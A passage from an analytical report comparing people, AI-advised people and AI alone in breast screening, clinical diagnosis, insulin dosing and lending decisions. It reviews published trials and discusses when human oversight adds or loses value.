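If the AI had cleared everyone with a score of 1 to 7 by itself, readings would have been about 81% below ordinary double reading, instead of 44%. The clinic would have avoided up to 253 false alarms, or 41% of the total, but missed up to six cancers. The remaining 238 cancers would still have been 35 more than double reading found in a group of the same size.

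A radiologist has to read about 5,000 of these low-risk mammograms to find one cancer. That takes 100 hours at the speed Lång and colleagues assume, 50 mammograms an hour. Whether the reading is worthwhile depends on what else the radiologist could do for patients in that time.

Six may be an undercount, since radiologists who know that a score is low may look less carefully. Some of the women also had private information, because the AI received only the image. Of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9, 114 happened because the woman had reported a symptom, such as a lump. A clinic could keep most of this information under bounded delegation by sending every woman who reports a symptom to a radiologist, whatever her score.

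In a Spanish trial of something close to this, the AI cleared the low-risk mammograms with no human reader, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The researchers also had all 31,301 women's mammograms read in the ordinary way for comparison. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, the AI approach reduced the workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%.

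Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?*, allow one minute of a radiologist's time for a reading and an hour for a recall. At those rates, the Spanish procedure saves about 21 hours of reading per 1,000 women, but additional recalls take up 7 of those hours.

Hovda and colleagues also report that reading screening mammograms takes up only about 9% of radiologists' working time at Norway's breast centres, so replacing one of the two readers would free 4.5%, and replacing both could free no more than 9%. If recalls rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take more time than replacing one reader had saved. Volume loss is therefore modest here, and a small change in the quality of the recall decisions can outweigh it.

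### AI reading alone

The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study came closer to measuring AI without human readers. Compared with two radiologists, one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers (interval 1.00 to 1.09), and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). Both were non-inferior to two radiologists. The advisory share is meaningless for cancers found, because AI alone found slightly fewer than the two radiologists did. The case for using AI alone would have to rest on saving labour.

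In that study, even "AI alone" involved people. Hernström and colleagues report that mammograms above a risk threshold went to a consensus meeting of two radiologists. The AI could clear a woman on its own, but recalling her required the radiologists.

AI looks stronger when compared with individual radiologists than with the pairs of readers that European programmes mostly use, because two readers catch some of each other's mistakes. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a system that, reading alone, outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists. That result doesn't show that the system would outperform a pair.

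The law may also keep a person involved. Hovda and colleagues read the European Union's AI Act as requiring human oversight of AI decisions in health care. They add that "oversight" still needs a definition, which might allow AI to read low-risk mammograms alone.

### Should the radiologist see the AI's answer?

An experiment with chest X-rays raises a different doubt about advisory use. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past cases under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities for each disease, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced specialists.

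The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The advisory share for a typical radiologist in this experiment was therefore about zero, far below the share of about half in the earlier laboratory studies. Seeing the clinical history did improve their diagnoses, so the radiologists had useful private information.

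The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, which improved their diagnoses when the AI was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the losses to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they counted the same X-ray twice, as the loan officer did with the bakery's accounts. In their model, the first mistake alone never makes advice harmful, because a radiologist who moves only part of the way towards the right answer is still better off, but double counting can move her past that answer.

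Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should diagnose each case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. Most cases were best left to the AI alone or to a radiologist who had not seen its prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own reading, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI. The result therefore depends on how radiologists use the prediction, which training might change.

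MASAI does not contradict this, because it compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, and never tested the AI alone. Every radiologist in the AI group saw the AI's score, and the group found more cancers, but the AI alone might have done better still on some mammograms, most likely those it scored 1 to 7. Both studies also support using the AI's prediction to decide who looks at a case, though MASAI used it only to choose between one radiologist and two.

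The form of the advice may also explain some of the difference. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a mammogram and check it, but a 40% probability of pneumonia gives her nothing specific to check. Practice may matter too. The increase in detection was 20% in MASAI's first analysis and 29% in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to trust the AI as they saw the results for the women they had recalled. The numbers are small enough that chance could also explain the change.

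Radiologists' use of AI changes with time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. Patient mortality did not change. That is reassuring, but mortality is too coarse a measure to show whether the radiologists had learned when the AI was right or had less time to disagree with it. Some still rejected half of its positive findings while others accepted nearly all, so unless their patients were very different, they cannot all have been using it well.

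## Diagnosis and treatment with language models

The programs that radiologists use give a score or mark a spot on an image. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can read a written account of a patient and suggest possible diagnoses, tests and a treatment, so it can advise on most of what a physician decides at a desk. Diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people in the United States each year, according to an estimate cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning. People who hope language models will reduce that number assume that a model's accuracy carries over to the physician who consults it, and the review points out that researchers seldom examine this assumption.

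### Fifty physicians and GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 American physicians on diagnosis in late 2023. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as medical reference sites and Google, and the other half had only their usual resources. Several generations of models have since replaced GPT-4. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases, which were based on real patients and included history, examination and laboratory results. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone on each case three times, and the graders did not know where any answer came from.

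The median score was 74% for physicians with their usual resources, 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Advice added 2 points and delegation would have added 18, so the advisory share was 0.11. The 2-point gain may be noise, since its 95% interval runs from −4 to 8. If the gain were 8 points, the share would be about one-half, using the 16-point lead that Goh and colleagues estimate for GPT-4 alone after adjustment. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a share as high as in the laboratory experiments.

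All 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used the chatbot. But 9 of the 25 physicians in the chatbot group had used such a model at most once before, and nobody trained them, while the researchers refined their prompt for the AI-alone test over several rounds. The physicians were in effect getting worse advice than the answers that scored 92%, so some of the gap comes from poor questions and not from rejecting good answers. The scoring may also have favored GPT-4 by rewarding complete lists of evidence, which software can write in almost no time but which used up some of a physician's ten minutes per case.

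### Two opinions side by side

A later trial used the same cases and scoring scheme but changed the procedure. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, recruited 70 physicians in December 2024 and January 2025. They wrote the instructions for a customised version of GPT-4 in advance, so a physician only had to paste in the case. The AI and the physician each gave an opinion. The system then listed where they agreed and disagreed in a table, with a short critique of every diagnosis, and the physician could question the system before giving a final answer.

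Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's opinion before forming their own and scored 85% on average. Another 43 answered first and scored 75%, then scored 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. The 75% is the baseline for both groups. The AI alone averaged 87%, so the advisory share was 0.83 when the AI went first and 0.58 when the physicians did. Everett and colleagues also report 90% for the AI alone, apparently a median, which would lower the shares to 0.67 and 0.47.

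Neither group differed significantly from the AI alone, but this is weak evidence that the groups and the AI performed equally well. The researchers planned for enough physicians to detect a 10-point difference between the two groups, and the AI-alone average comes from only 30 answers.

Neither the AI alone nor the unaided physicians did better than in the first trial, which suggests that most of the loss in 2023 came from how physicians obtained and used the advice. A physician with an ordinary chatbot has to think of the right question, read a long reply and notice where it conflicts with her own view, all of which the later system did for her.

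Still, nobody in the later trial used plain GPT-4, so the comparison is between two groups of physicians from trials a year apart. The later group had more experience with AI, and only 6 of the 70 had never used it. Experience may have mattered in the first trial too, since physicians who used a chatbot at least monthly gained an estimated 5 points from GPT-4 and the rest gained nothing, although both intervals include zero. The physicians who answered first in the later trial also looked at each case twice, which might have helped a little even without the AI.

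When physicians typed in their own answers first, the AI tended to repeat them, despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when she answered first and 3% of the time when the AI did. An opinion that echoes the physician's isn't independent, so it gives her little new information, and she may take it as confirmation. This is the overlap problem from the laboratory section, but here the software creates the overlap. A hospital could avoid it by running the AI before anyone enters an opinion and hiding the result until the physician has answered.

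With the improved procedure, physicians spent an average of 631 seconds on a case when the AI went first and 688 seconds when they went first. In the first trial, GPT-4 did not make physicians significantly faster. The advisory shares above measure only the quality of the answers and would be lower if they also accounted for physicians' time.

### Treatment decisions and emergency cases

Advice from the same GPT-4 did much better on questions about what to do next for a patient. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) reports results from an earlier study of five such cases. The median score was 34% for physicians with their usual resources, 41% for physicians with GPT-4 and 42% for GPT-4 alone. Advice therefore captured 7 of the 8 points that delegation would have added, an advisory share of 0.88. This share is unstable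 because the gain from delegation was so small.

A small study of five cases, *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, had similar results. Physicians averaged 29.0 points alone and 33.6 with AI, and the AI alone averaged 33.8.

| Source | Task | Physicians | With AI | AI alone | Advisory share |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Goh and colleagues | Diagnosis, ordinary chatbot | 74% | 76% | 92% | 0.11 |
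| Everett and colleagues | Diagnosis, physician first | 75% | 82% | 87% | 0.58 |
| Everett and colleagues | Diagnosis, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 0.83 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Next steps in care | 34% | 41% | 42% | 0.88 |
| *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* | Traditional Chinese medicine | 29.0 | 33.6 | 33.8 | 0.96 |

A share of 0.96 could mean that the physicians copied the AI. Their scores varied about twice as much as the AI's, so at least some of them must have given different answers, but we can't tell from the averages how many examined the AI's answers before deciding whether to use them.

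The high share for next steps in care also depends on GPT-4 being a mediocre adviser. Brodeur and colleagues gave the same five cases to o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It scored 86% alone, but they did not test physicians advised by it. To keep the share at 0.88, advised physicians would have to score about 80%, more than double their unaided score. They would have to accept many answers they would not have reached themselves, and the heart-sound experiment below gives a reason to worry about the consequences.

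Brodeur and colleagues also tested AI on 79 real emergency patients at a Boston hospital, in a study whose final version appeared in *Science* in April 2026. The model, o1, and two experienced physicians each gave a diagnosis from the patient's record at three points: on arrival, after an emergency physician had seen the patient, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other physicians judged the answers and could rarely tell which came from the AI. On arrival, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 66% of cases, against 54% and 48% for the two physicians. On admission, the figures were 80%, 76% and 68%. As more information was added to the record, o1's lead over the physicians' average shrank from about 15 percentage points to about 8.

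These figures cover people alone and AI alone, but not physicians advised by AI, so they can't be used to calculate an advisory share. They also leave out private information, because the two physicians never met the patients and had only the text that o1 had, most of it written by colleagues who had seen and listened to the patients. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Narang (2026, *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*) that the models are good at combining information that a physician has selected, but can't examine a patient or hear the hesitation in her voice. An emergency physician mainly decides how urgent the case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, and a better diagnosis only sometimes helps with those decisions.

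Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026) reports that they found AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams outperformed both the clinician and the AI less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. Everett and colleagues' design, which put the clinician's and the AI's opinions in one table, fits that finding.

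*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised simulation in which the AI advised physicians during the consultation. The advised physicians' odds of success were 1.24 times those of the AI alone. The interval, from 0.45 to 3.44, is compatible with both human-AI synergy and a large loss relative to the AI alone.

### Real patients in Kenya

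Rodman thinks the most obvious use for these models is to warn a physician who is heading in the wrong direction. A chain of clinics in and around Nairobi already has a similar system. It reads the notes as the clinician types them, comments automatically, and shows a red alert when it classifies them as incorrect or harmful. The clinician can ignore the alert.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested the system in 16 of the clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the system. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and do much of the work that physicians do in richer countries. They saw 9,691 patients, and experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

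Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the AI and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the interval around that estimate runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

The AI did improve the clinicians' notes. Expert reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan in them. The software cost about 4 US cents per patient, and the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups.

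The red alerts are rare evidence of override loss in ordinary practice. A panel reviewed 1,000 of them and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged their response unjustified in 716 cases. Full acceptances and outright rejections together number only 427, so in at least 289 of the unjustified cases clinicians had followed the advice in part, and a count of rejected alerts would miss these.

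Much of the advice was ignored, with little effect on patients, partly because treatment failed for only 2% of them. More than half had an infection or fever, which often clears up whatever the clinician writes. Even a perfect AI could have prevented only 20 failures per 1,000 patients, and nobody tested how many the AI would have prevented by itself. The trial was also too small to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions, which a later calculation found would take more than 100,000 patients.

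### Following an AI that has stopped working

The AI worked properly in all these trials, but hospitals also keep physicians in charge in case it fails. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested how well that safeguard works. They used an AI that labelled heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal, not a language model, and controlled its accuracy.

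The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. Each participant then classified 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The AI was right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the last. The last block also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something had broken.

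Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so at 58% accuracy they still followed it 42% of the time. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

Half the participants answered before seeing the AI's advice, which the researchers had expected to help them resist bad advice. In the last block, this half scored 52%, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. The first group's unaided answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell, and it fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves when they and the AI disagreed. If so, hospitals should be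 careful about how they present accuracy figures to staff, since a figure from testing no longer applies once the equipment fails.

When the AI in the experiment was working well, participants did 9 points worse than it would have done alone, but when it was always wrong, they corrected more than half of its errors. If all errors are equally harmful, an AI like this would have to be completely broken about 13% of the time before keeping the participants in charge did more good than harm on average. A hospital would surely notice a failure that frequent. But even a short failure can harm every patient seen that day, and the participants would have prevented more than half of those errors.

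A real malfunction might also be subtler or more gradual than this one, and experienced cardiologists might do better than this group, nearly half of whom had no professional experience. Schlicker and colleagues propose that hospitals and developers share the job of detecting failures, because they can see results across many patients. They could easily spot a sharp rise in the proportion of hearts that the AI classifies as normal in a week's figures, whereas a clinician looking at one patient would find it very hard to notice.

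### Insulin doses

Patients with type 2 diabetes who start on insulin usually begin with a low dose and raise it in small steps until their blood sugar settles in the right range. In a randomised trial in 2023, a voice-based AI adjusted the dose for some patients, and physicians adjusted it as usual for the rest. The median time to reach the best dose was 15 days with the AI and more than 56 days without it, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

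This is bounded delegation, because the AI could change only the dose of one drug, and only for people whom a physician had already diagnosed and put on insulin. The AI may simply have adjusted doses more often than physicians did, so the result doesn't prove that it judges them better.

Suppose a patient's dose needs to go up eight steps, and the rule is to raise it one step if her morning readings are still too high. An AI that speaks to her at home and changes the dose every two days gets her there in 16 days, while a physician who sees her every two weeks takes 112 days. Both make the same decision from the same readings, so in this example the whole gain comes from removing delay.

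Advice could capture much of that gain if approval were quick. If the AI proposes each change and a nurse approves it the same day, the patient still takes about 16 days, and the advisory share is close to 1. If a physician approves changes once a week, the patient takes 56 days. That saves 56 of the 96 days that delegation would save, a share of 0.58. But same-day approval would require someone to be available to approve several small changes a week for every patient. Nearly all of these changes would be routine, so approval would soon become nominal.

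To separate the two explanations, a trial would need a third group, in which a nurse phones patients as often as the AI does and applies the same rule. If that group also took about 15 days, the AI's contribution would be cheap, frequent contact, which is still valuable where nurses are scarce.

### The case for removing the physician

Most medical organisations assume that physicians will stay in charge. The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence", and the physician Robert Wachter has predicted that AI-aided physicians will provide the best care and AI alone the "economy class". *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, *JAMA*, August 2026) instead predicts that AI alone will give better care than physicians, with or without AI, at least in the parts of medicine that consist of thinking.

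Ezekiel Emanuel is a bioethicist and former White House adviser on health policy. Two of his three co-authors would gain if the argument persuaded people. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI. These interests are a reason to check their choice of evidence carefully, though they don't make the argument wrong.

They begin by claiming that AI already equals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Medical Economics describes some of the studies they cite. Physicians who reviewed 159 simulated consultations gave Google's AMIE system a favorable rating 97% of the time for drawing out the patient's complaint, compared with 50% for human physicians. OpenAI's o3 ranked the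 correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. In a set of 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system solved about four times as many as physicians did, at lower cost.

The claim is well supported for written cases, and the results from Goh and colleagues and from the Boston emergency department are consistent with it. The size of AI's lead is less certain because the physicians in the Microsoft comparison had no colleagues, textbooks or internet access, whereas a physician who met such a case in practice would look things up or call a specialist. There is far less evidence for patients seen in person. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations and that physicians have matched or outperformed AI in a few recent studies, including some studies of cases with unusual features.

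They also expect the gap to widen, because AI is improving while physicians lose skill by relying on it. AI's improvement is hard to dispute after the jump from 42% to 86% on the same five cases within two generations of models. The evidence that physicians are losing skill is thin. Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented a loss of skill among endoscopists who worked with AI during colonoscopies. But spotting growths on a live video is very different from working out a diagnosis, and none of the trials with language models followed physicians long enough to find out whether they lose skill too.

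A loss of skill would also distort the advisory share. Suppose physicians' unaided score in the second trial fell from 75% to 70%, while their score with advice stayed at 85% and the AI's at 87%. The share would rise from 0.83 to 0.88 only because physicians had become worse without advice.

The essay's central premise is that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, it is also better than physicians with AI, so a physician who checks its work does more harm than good. Emanuel and colleagues rely on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, on the review of 52 medical studies, and on chess, where they say programs alone had surpassed the best human-program teams by 2017. They argue that adding a physician makes results worse because physicians lose skill and because experts are especially prone to algorithm aversion.

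The trials support a weaker version of this premise. Physicians with AI did not clearly beat a superior AI in any of the trials above, so it is reasonable to doubt that a physician's approval will raise accuracy on a written case. But the loss of accuracy depends greatly on the procedure. It was 16 points with an ordinary chatbot and 2 to 5 points, too small to distinguish from zero, when the system set out both opinions. A hospital that cared about accountability might well accept a loss of 2 points.

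Some evidence contradicts even the weaker version. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on research led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, in which combinations of human and AI diagnoses were the most accurate because people and AI make different mistakes. Combining separate diagnoses is different from advising a physician who then decides, but the result shows that physicians can have something to add to a diagnosis even when they fail to add it by reviewing the AI's answer.

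The premise also depends on both sides having the same information. That holds in chess and in a written case, but in a clinic the physician may notice that a patient who denies drinking smells of alcohol. The AI can use this too if she types it in, but it still depends on someone to notice.

Some of the essay's critics question whether better performance on these tasks means better care. In his reply, *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, the physician Sumant Ranji points out that over decades of attempts to improve hospitals by measuring them, hospitals often got better at what was measured, such as following a guideline, without patients getting healthier. He cites the Kenyan trial, where the notes improved but treatment failure did not significantly change. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers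 usually measured short-term performance on a task and not what happened to patients.

Ranji's objection is sound, but it applies to both sides. The Kenyan trial tested advice, which clinicians often followed only in part, so it doesn't show how the AI would have done alone. If anything, the panel's verdict on the red alerts is the best evidence from real patients that clinicians waste good advice. If better diagnoses don't lead to better health, that weakens the case for AI-aided physicians as much as the case for AI alone.

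Replying for the AMA, its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, and he doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. This doesn't adequately answer the essay, because Emanuel and colleagues limit their claim to cognitive tasks and accept that robots can't yet perform surgery or deliver babies by themselves. Whyte's argument is stronger if patients withhold information from software, or ignore its instructions, because they don't trust it, since the AI's results with real patients would then be worse than its results on paper.

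The essay concludes that AI will be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" areas of medicine by 2030. "Some" is plausible, since AI did something close to this with insulin in 2023. Whether "many" is plausible depends on a comparison that none of these trials made, between real patients treated by an AI alone and similar patients whose physicians have the same AI's advice. That trial will be hard to run. According to Medical Economics, rules on liability, licensing and payment limit how far anyone can test AI alone on patients, and Axios reports that it is still largely unsettled who would be liable for its errors. The insulin trial was easier because the AI controlled only one drug, and regular blood-sugar readings showed whether the dose was right.

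## Lending decisions

Lending records are useful for comparing people with AI because lenders can measure their decisions in money, and some let software decide alone on a large scale. But a more profitable loan is not always a sign of better judgment, since profit depends on the loan's size and interest rate as well as on whether the borrower repays.

### Car loans decided by people or by a program

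Starting in 2013, a large American lender to car buyers with poor credit ran an experiment for several years. Car dealers send each customer's loan application to several lenders, which bid for the loans they want by offering terms. This lender randomly assigned applications either to its underwriters, the staff who decide whether to bid and on what terms, or to a program that made those decisions alone. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compares the roughly 140,000 loans that resulted from about 2 million applications.

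The underwriters' loans made a profit of 26.4% on the money invested. The program's loans made 2.7 percentage points more, which is 10.2% more profit, and their default rate was 1.6 points lower, a 6.8% reduction. About two-fifths of the loans were still running when the data ended, so Jansen and colleagues had to estimate part of the profit. But among nearly 19,000 loans old enough to have run their full term, the program's loans still made 2.5 points more profit, so the estimates can't explain the difference.

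The program led partly because the underwriters worked with cruder tools. According to Jansen and colleagues, the lender's guidelines helped underwriters sort borrowers into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. The program used an equation to calculate each borrower's individual risk. Suppose a tier covers everyone with a 15% to 25% chance of default and charges them all 19%. A borrower at 24% pays too little for her risk, while a borrower at 16% pays too much and may take a rival's offer, leaving the lender with too many of the riskier borrowers.

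Tiers work well enough for simple cases, where underwriters and the program did about equally well, but badly when several risks combine, such as a low credit score and heavy debts. The program led underwriters by 4.2 points on loans with both of these risks, compared with 1.8 points on other loans.

The other reason is that the underwriters earned commission. A low interest rate wins more bids, so they had a motive to charge less than the risk justified. For risky borrowers, the lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value ($12,500 on a $10,000 car), and an underwriter who wanted to exceed that limit needed an exception and had to charge more. Just below the limit, underwriters could offer risky borrowers low rates without breaking any rule, and their loans bunched there. The program's profit lead was 7.5 points on loans just below the limit, compared with 2.3 points on other loans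 near it.

The lower rates don't seem to have won much additional business, which might have made them worthwhile. Jansen and colleagues noted in an early draft that the underwriters and the program produced roughly the same number of loans.

The 10.2% reflects two changes the lender made at the same time: who analyzed the loans and who had authority to decide. The underwriters had credit scores and guidelines to help them, but they never saw the program's recommendation, so the figure doesn't measure the value of letting the program decide rather than advise. Separating the two effects would take a third group, of underwriters who see the program's terms and can change them.

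Such a group would probably recover a good part of the lead on complicated loans, since it could use the equation instead of the tiers. It would probably recover less near the limit, because a better estimate of risk does not stop anyone from chasing commission. The lender could deal with that without delegating anything, by paying underwriters for the profit on their loans rather than for winning them.

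The underwriters had some private information, because dealers sometimes told them things that helped a borrower get credit. But dealers want the sale to go through, so they are a poor source. Their information did not make up for the underwriters' disadvantages.

The experiment also covered only years of steady growth, when a program trained on past loans should do well. *When Models Fail* notes that car lenders differ greatly in how much underwriting they automate, despite results like these, and examines how automated systems performed during the COVID-19 pandemic as a possible reason. If these systems do badly in such shocks, the average from 2013 to 2019 overstates the value of delegation.

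### A Chinese lender that took decisions back from its AI

At a company in Zhejiang province that lends to small businesses, loan officers made every decision from 2016 to 2020, and an AI decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, officers have made the final decision after seeing the AI's recommendation. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for bringing the officers back. Regulators had capped the company's interest rates at 24%, so the AI could no longer cover high risks by charging more. Competition was also pushing the company towards borrowers whose data were less informative.

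The AI analyzes over 20,000 variables and recommends whether to approve the loan, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the case at random to an officer, who interviews the applicant online for about half an hour, sets the final terms and writes down the reasons.

Profits in the three periods aren't comparable, because the market, the rules and the officers all changed. Chen and colleagues instead took 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024 and compared the actual profit on each with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned. The officers' decisions earned 13,153 yuan per loan on average, and the AI's would have earned an estimated 12,109. The officers improved the profit on 57% of the loans and reduced it on the other 43%.

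If the AI alone is more profitable than unaided officers, this result, taken at face value, shows human-AI synergy and an advisory share above 1. The officers' lead of 1,044 yuan per loan would cover the cost of a half-hour interview many times over, although officers also interview applicants they reject.

### How much of the gain comes from lending more

The officers' loans were 27% larger than the AI's on average, at 161,846 yuan against 126,947. Their average interest rate was also lower, at 14.5% against an estimated 16.4% for the AI. A larger loan earns more interest even if the officer judges the borrower no better than the AI does. In Chen and colleagues' results, the difference in loan size accounts for about 37% of the variation in how much officers added or lost, far more than the difference in any other loan term.

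In one loan that Chen and colleagues use as an example, the AI recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, but the officer set the limit at 200,000 yuan and the rate at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and the company earned 5,933 yuan. To estimate the profit under the AI's terms, Chen and colleagues assume that half the limit would have meant half the borrowing. The company would have earned 3,491 yuan on a 50,000 yuan loan, so the officer appears to have added 2,442 yuan, though this figure depends heavily on the borrowing assumption.

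But the AI's limit would have allowed the borrower to draw the same 100,000 yuan. If he had, the company would have earned twice 3,491, or 6,982, and the officer's decision would have cost it 1,049.

The same problem affects the averages. For every 100 yuan of credit limit, the officers' decisions earned about 8.1 yuan and the AI's about 9.5. If the AI's loans had been 27% larger and just as profitable per yuan, they would have earned around 15,400 yuan each, compared with 13,153 for the officers' loans. This estimate is rough because borrowers don't always draw their full limit, and some would have refused the AI's higher rates.

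Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by showing that borrowers with higher limits draw more. But officers may give higher limits to people who already want to borrow more, in which case the higher limits don't cause the extra borrowing.

The estimate may understate the officers' contribution. The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of these loans, more than 11,000, and the company recovered the principal on nearly all the loans in the sample. If the company had money to spare, it would have earned nothing on those 11,000 loans without the officers, and their contribution would be far larger than 1,044 yuan per loan. Chen and colleagues assume instead that the company would have lent this money to other borrowers at the average rate, yet they also assume that money left over from the AI's smaller limits would have earned nothing. The AI probably did better than the officers if the company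 could always find another borrower, but the officers probably did better if the money would have gone unused.

The estimate also assumes that borrowers would have defaulted equally often on the AI's terms, so it leaves out any defaults the AI's caution might have prevented. Caution was worth little in 2024 because the company is good at collecting debts. It contacts borrowers' relatives and associates and eventually sues, and China has no personal bankruptcy. The profit figures exclude the cost of collection, which might be less effective in a recession.

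Chen and colleagues had data only on approved loans, because Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping records on rejected applicants. The company told them that officers rarely reject a loan that the AI has approved, so the missing cases should mostly be loans that both the AI and the officer rejected. The study's data would not show any loss from officers rejecting sound loans that the AI had approved.

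### When officers helped and when they did harm

Knowing which overrides to allow matters more to a lender than the average. Chen and colleagues looked for conditions under which officers did better or worse compared with the AI. One was soft information, meaning facts that are hard to put into a database, such as whether a borrower's children would help with the payments. Soft information is the main form of private information in lending, and the researchers identified it from the officers' written reasons.

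The table gives the change in an officer's contribution, in percentage points of the amount lent. The first column uses the original assumption that borrowers draw less when their limit is lower. The second uses the assumption that they draw the same amount either way, as long as the AI's limit allows it. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the 10% level.

| Condition | Borrowing depends on limit | Same borrowing |
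|---|---:|---:|
| Long written comments | +0.29 | +0.17* |
| Business prospects discussed | +0.18* | +0.10* |
| Family support | +0.36 | +0.13* |
| Lawsuit or odd cash flow explained | +0.34 | +0.18 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | +0.16 | +0.14 |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | −1.17 | −0.89 |
| Application from a remote area | −0.56 | −0.41 |
| Officer behind colleagues in approvals | −0.64 | −0.41 |
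| Borrower has loans elsewhere | −1.44 | −0.57 |
| Officer requests data the AI already has | −0.20* | −0.12* |
| Busiest hours of the day | −0.24 | −0.10* |
| Days around public holidays | −0.34 | −0.02* |

Soft information helped, but only two of its five indicators remain significant in the second column. The three conditions in the middle of the table, which concern officers' incentives, remain significant under both assumptions. An officer may be too generous to an applicant from the officer's home area, or approve doubtful loans to catch up with colleagues, whose progress appears on a large screen in the meeting room. Applications from remote areas did worse, probably because officers seldom visit to check on the sales staff who prepare them.

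Chen and colleagues treat loans to borrowers with other debts as a sign of algorithm aversion, since officers should know that the AI is better at complicated cases. One officer told them that people with over ten years' experience have "better judgement than the model". But officers may just find these borrowers hard to assess, as the American underwriters did with complicated loans. The evidence that fatigue causes bad overrides is also weak, because the effects of busy hours and holidays shrink to almost nothing in the second column.

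None of these conditions explains much of the difference between good and bad overrides. Even the strongest, combined with the month, the industry and the identity of the officer, accounts for only 2.4% of the variation. Their effects are averages over thousands of loans, and the company couldn't use them to tell whether a particular override was a mistake.

### What happened when the company changed its incentives

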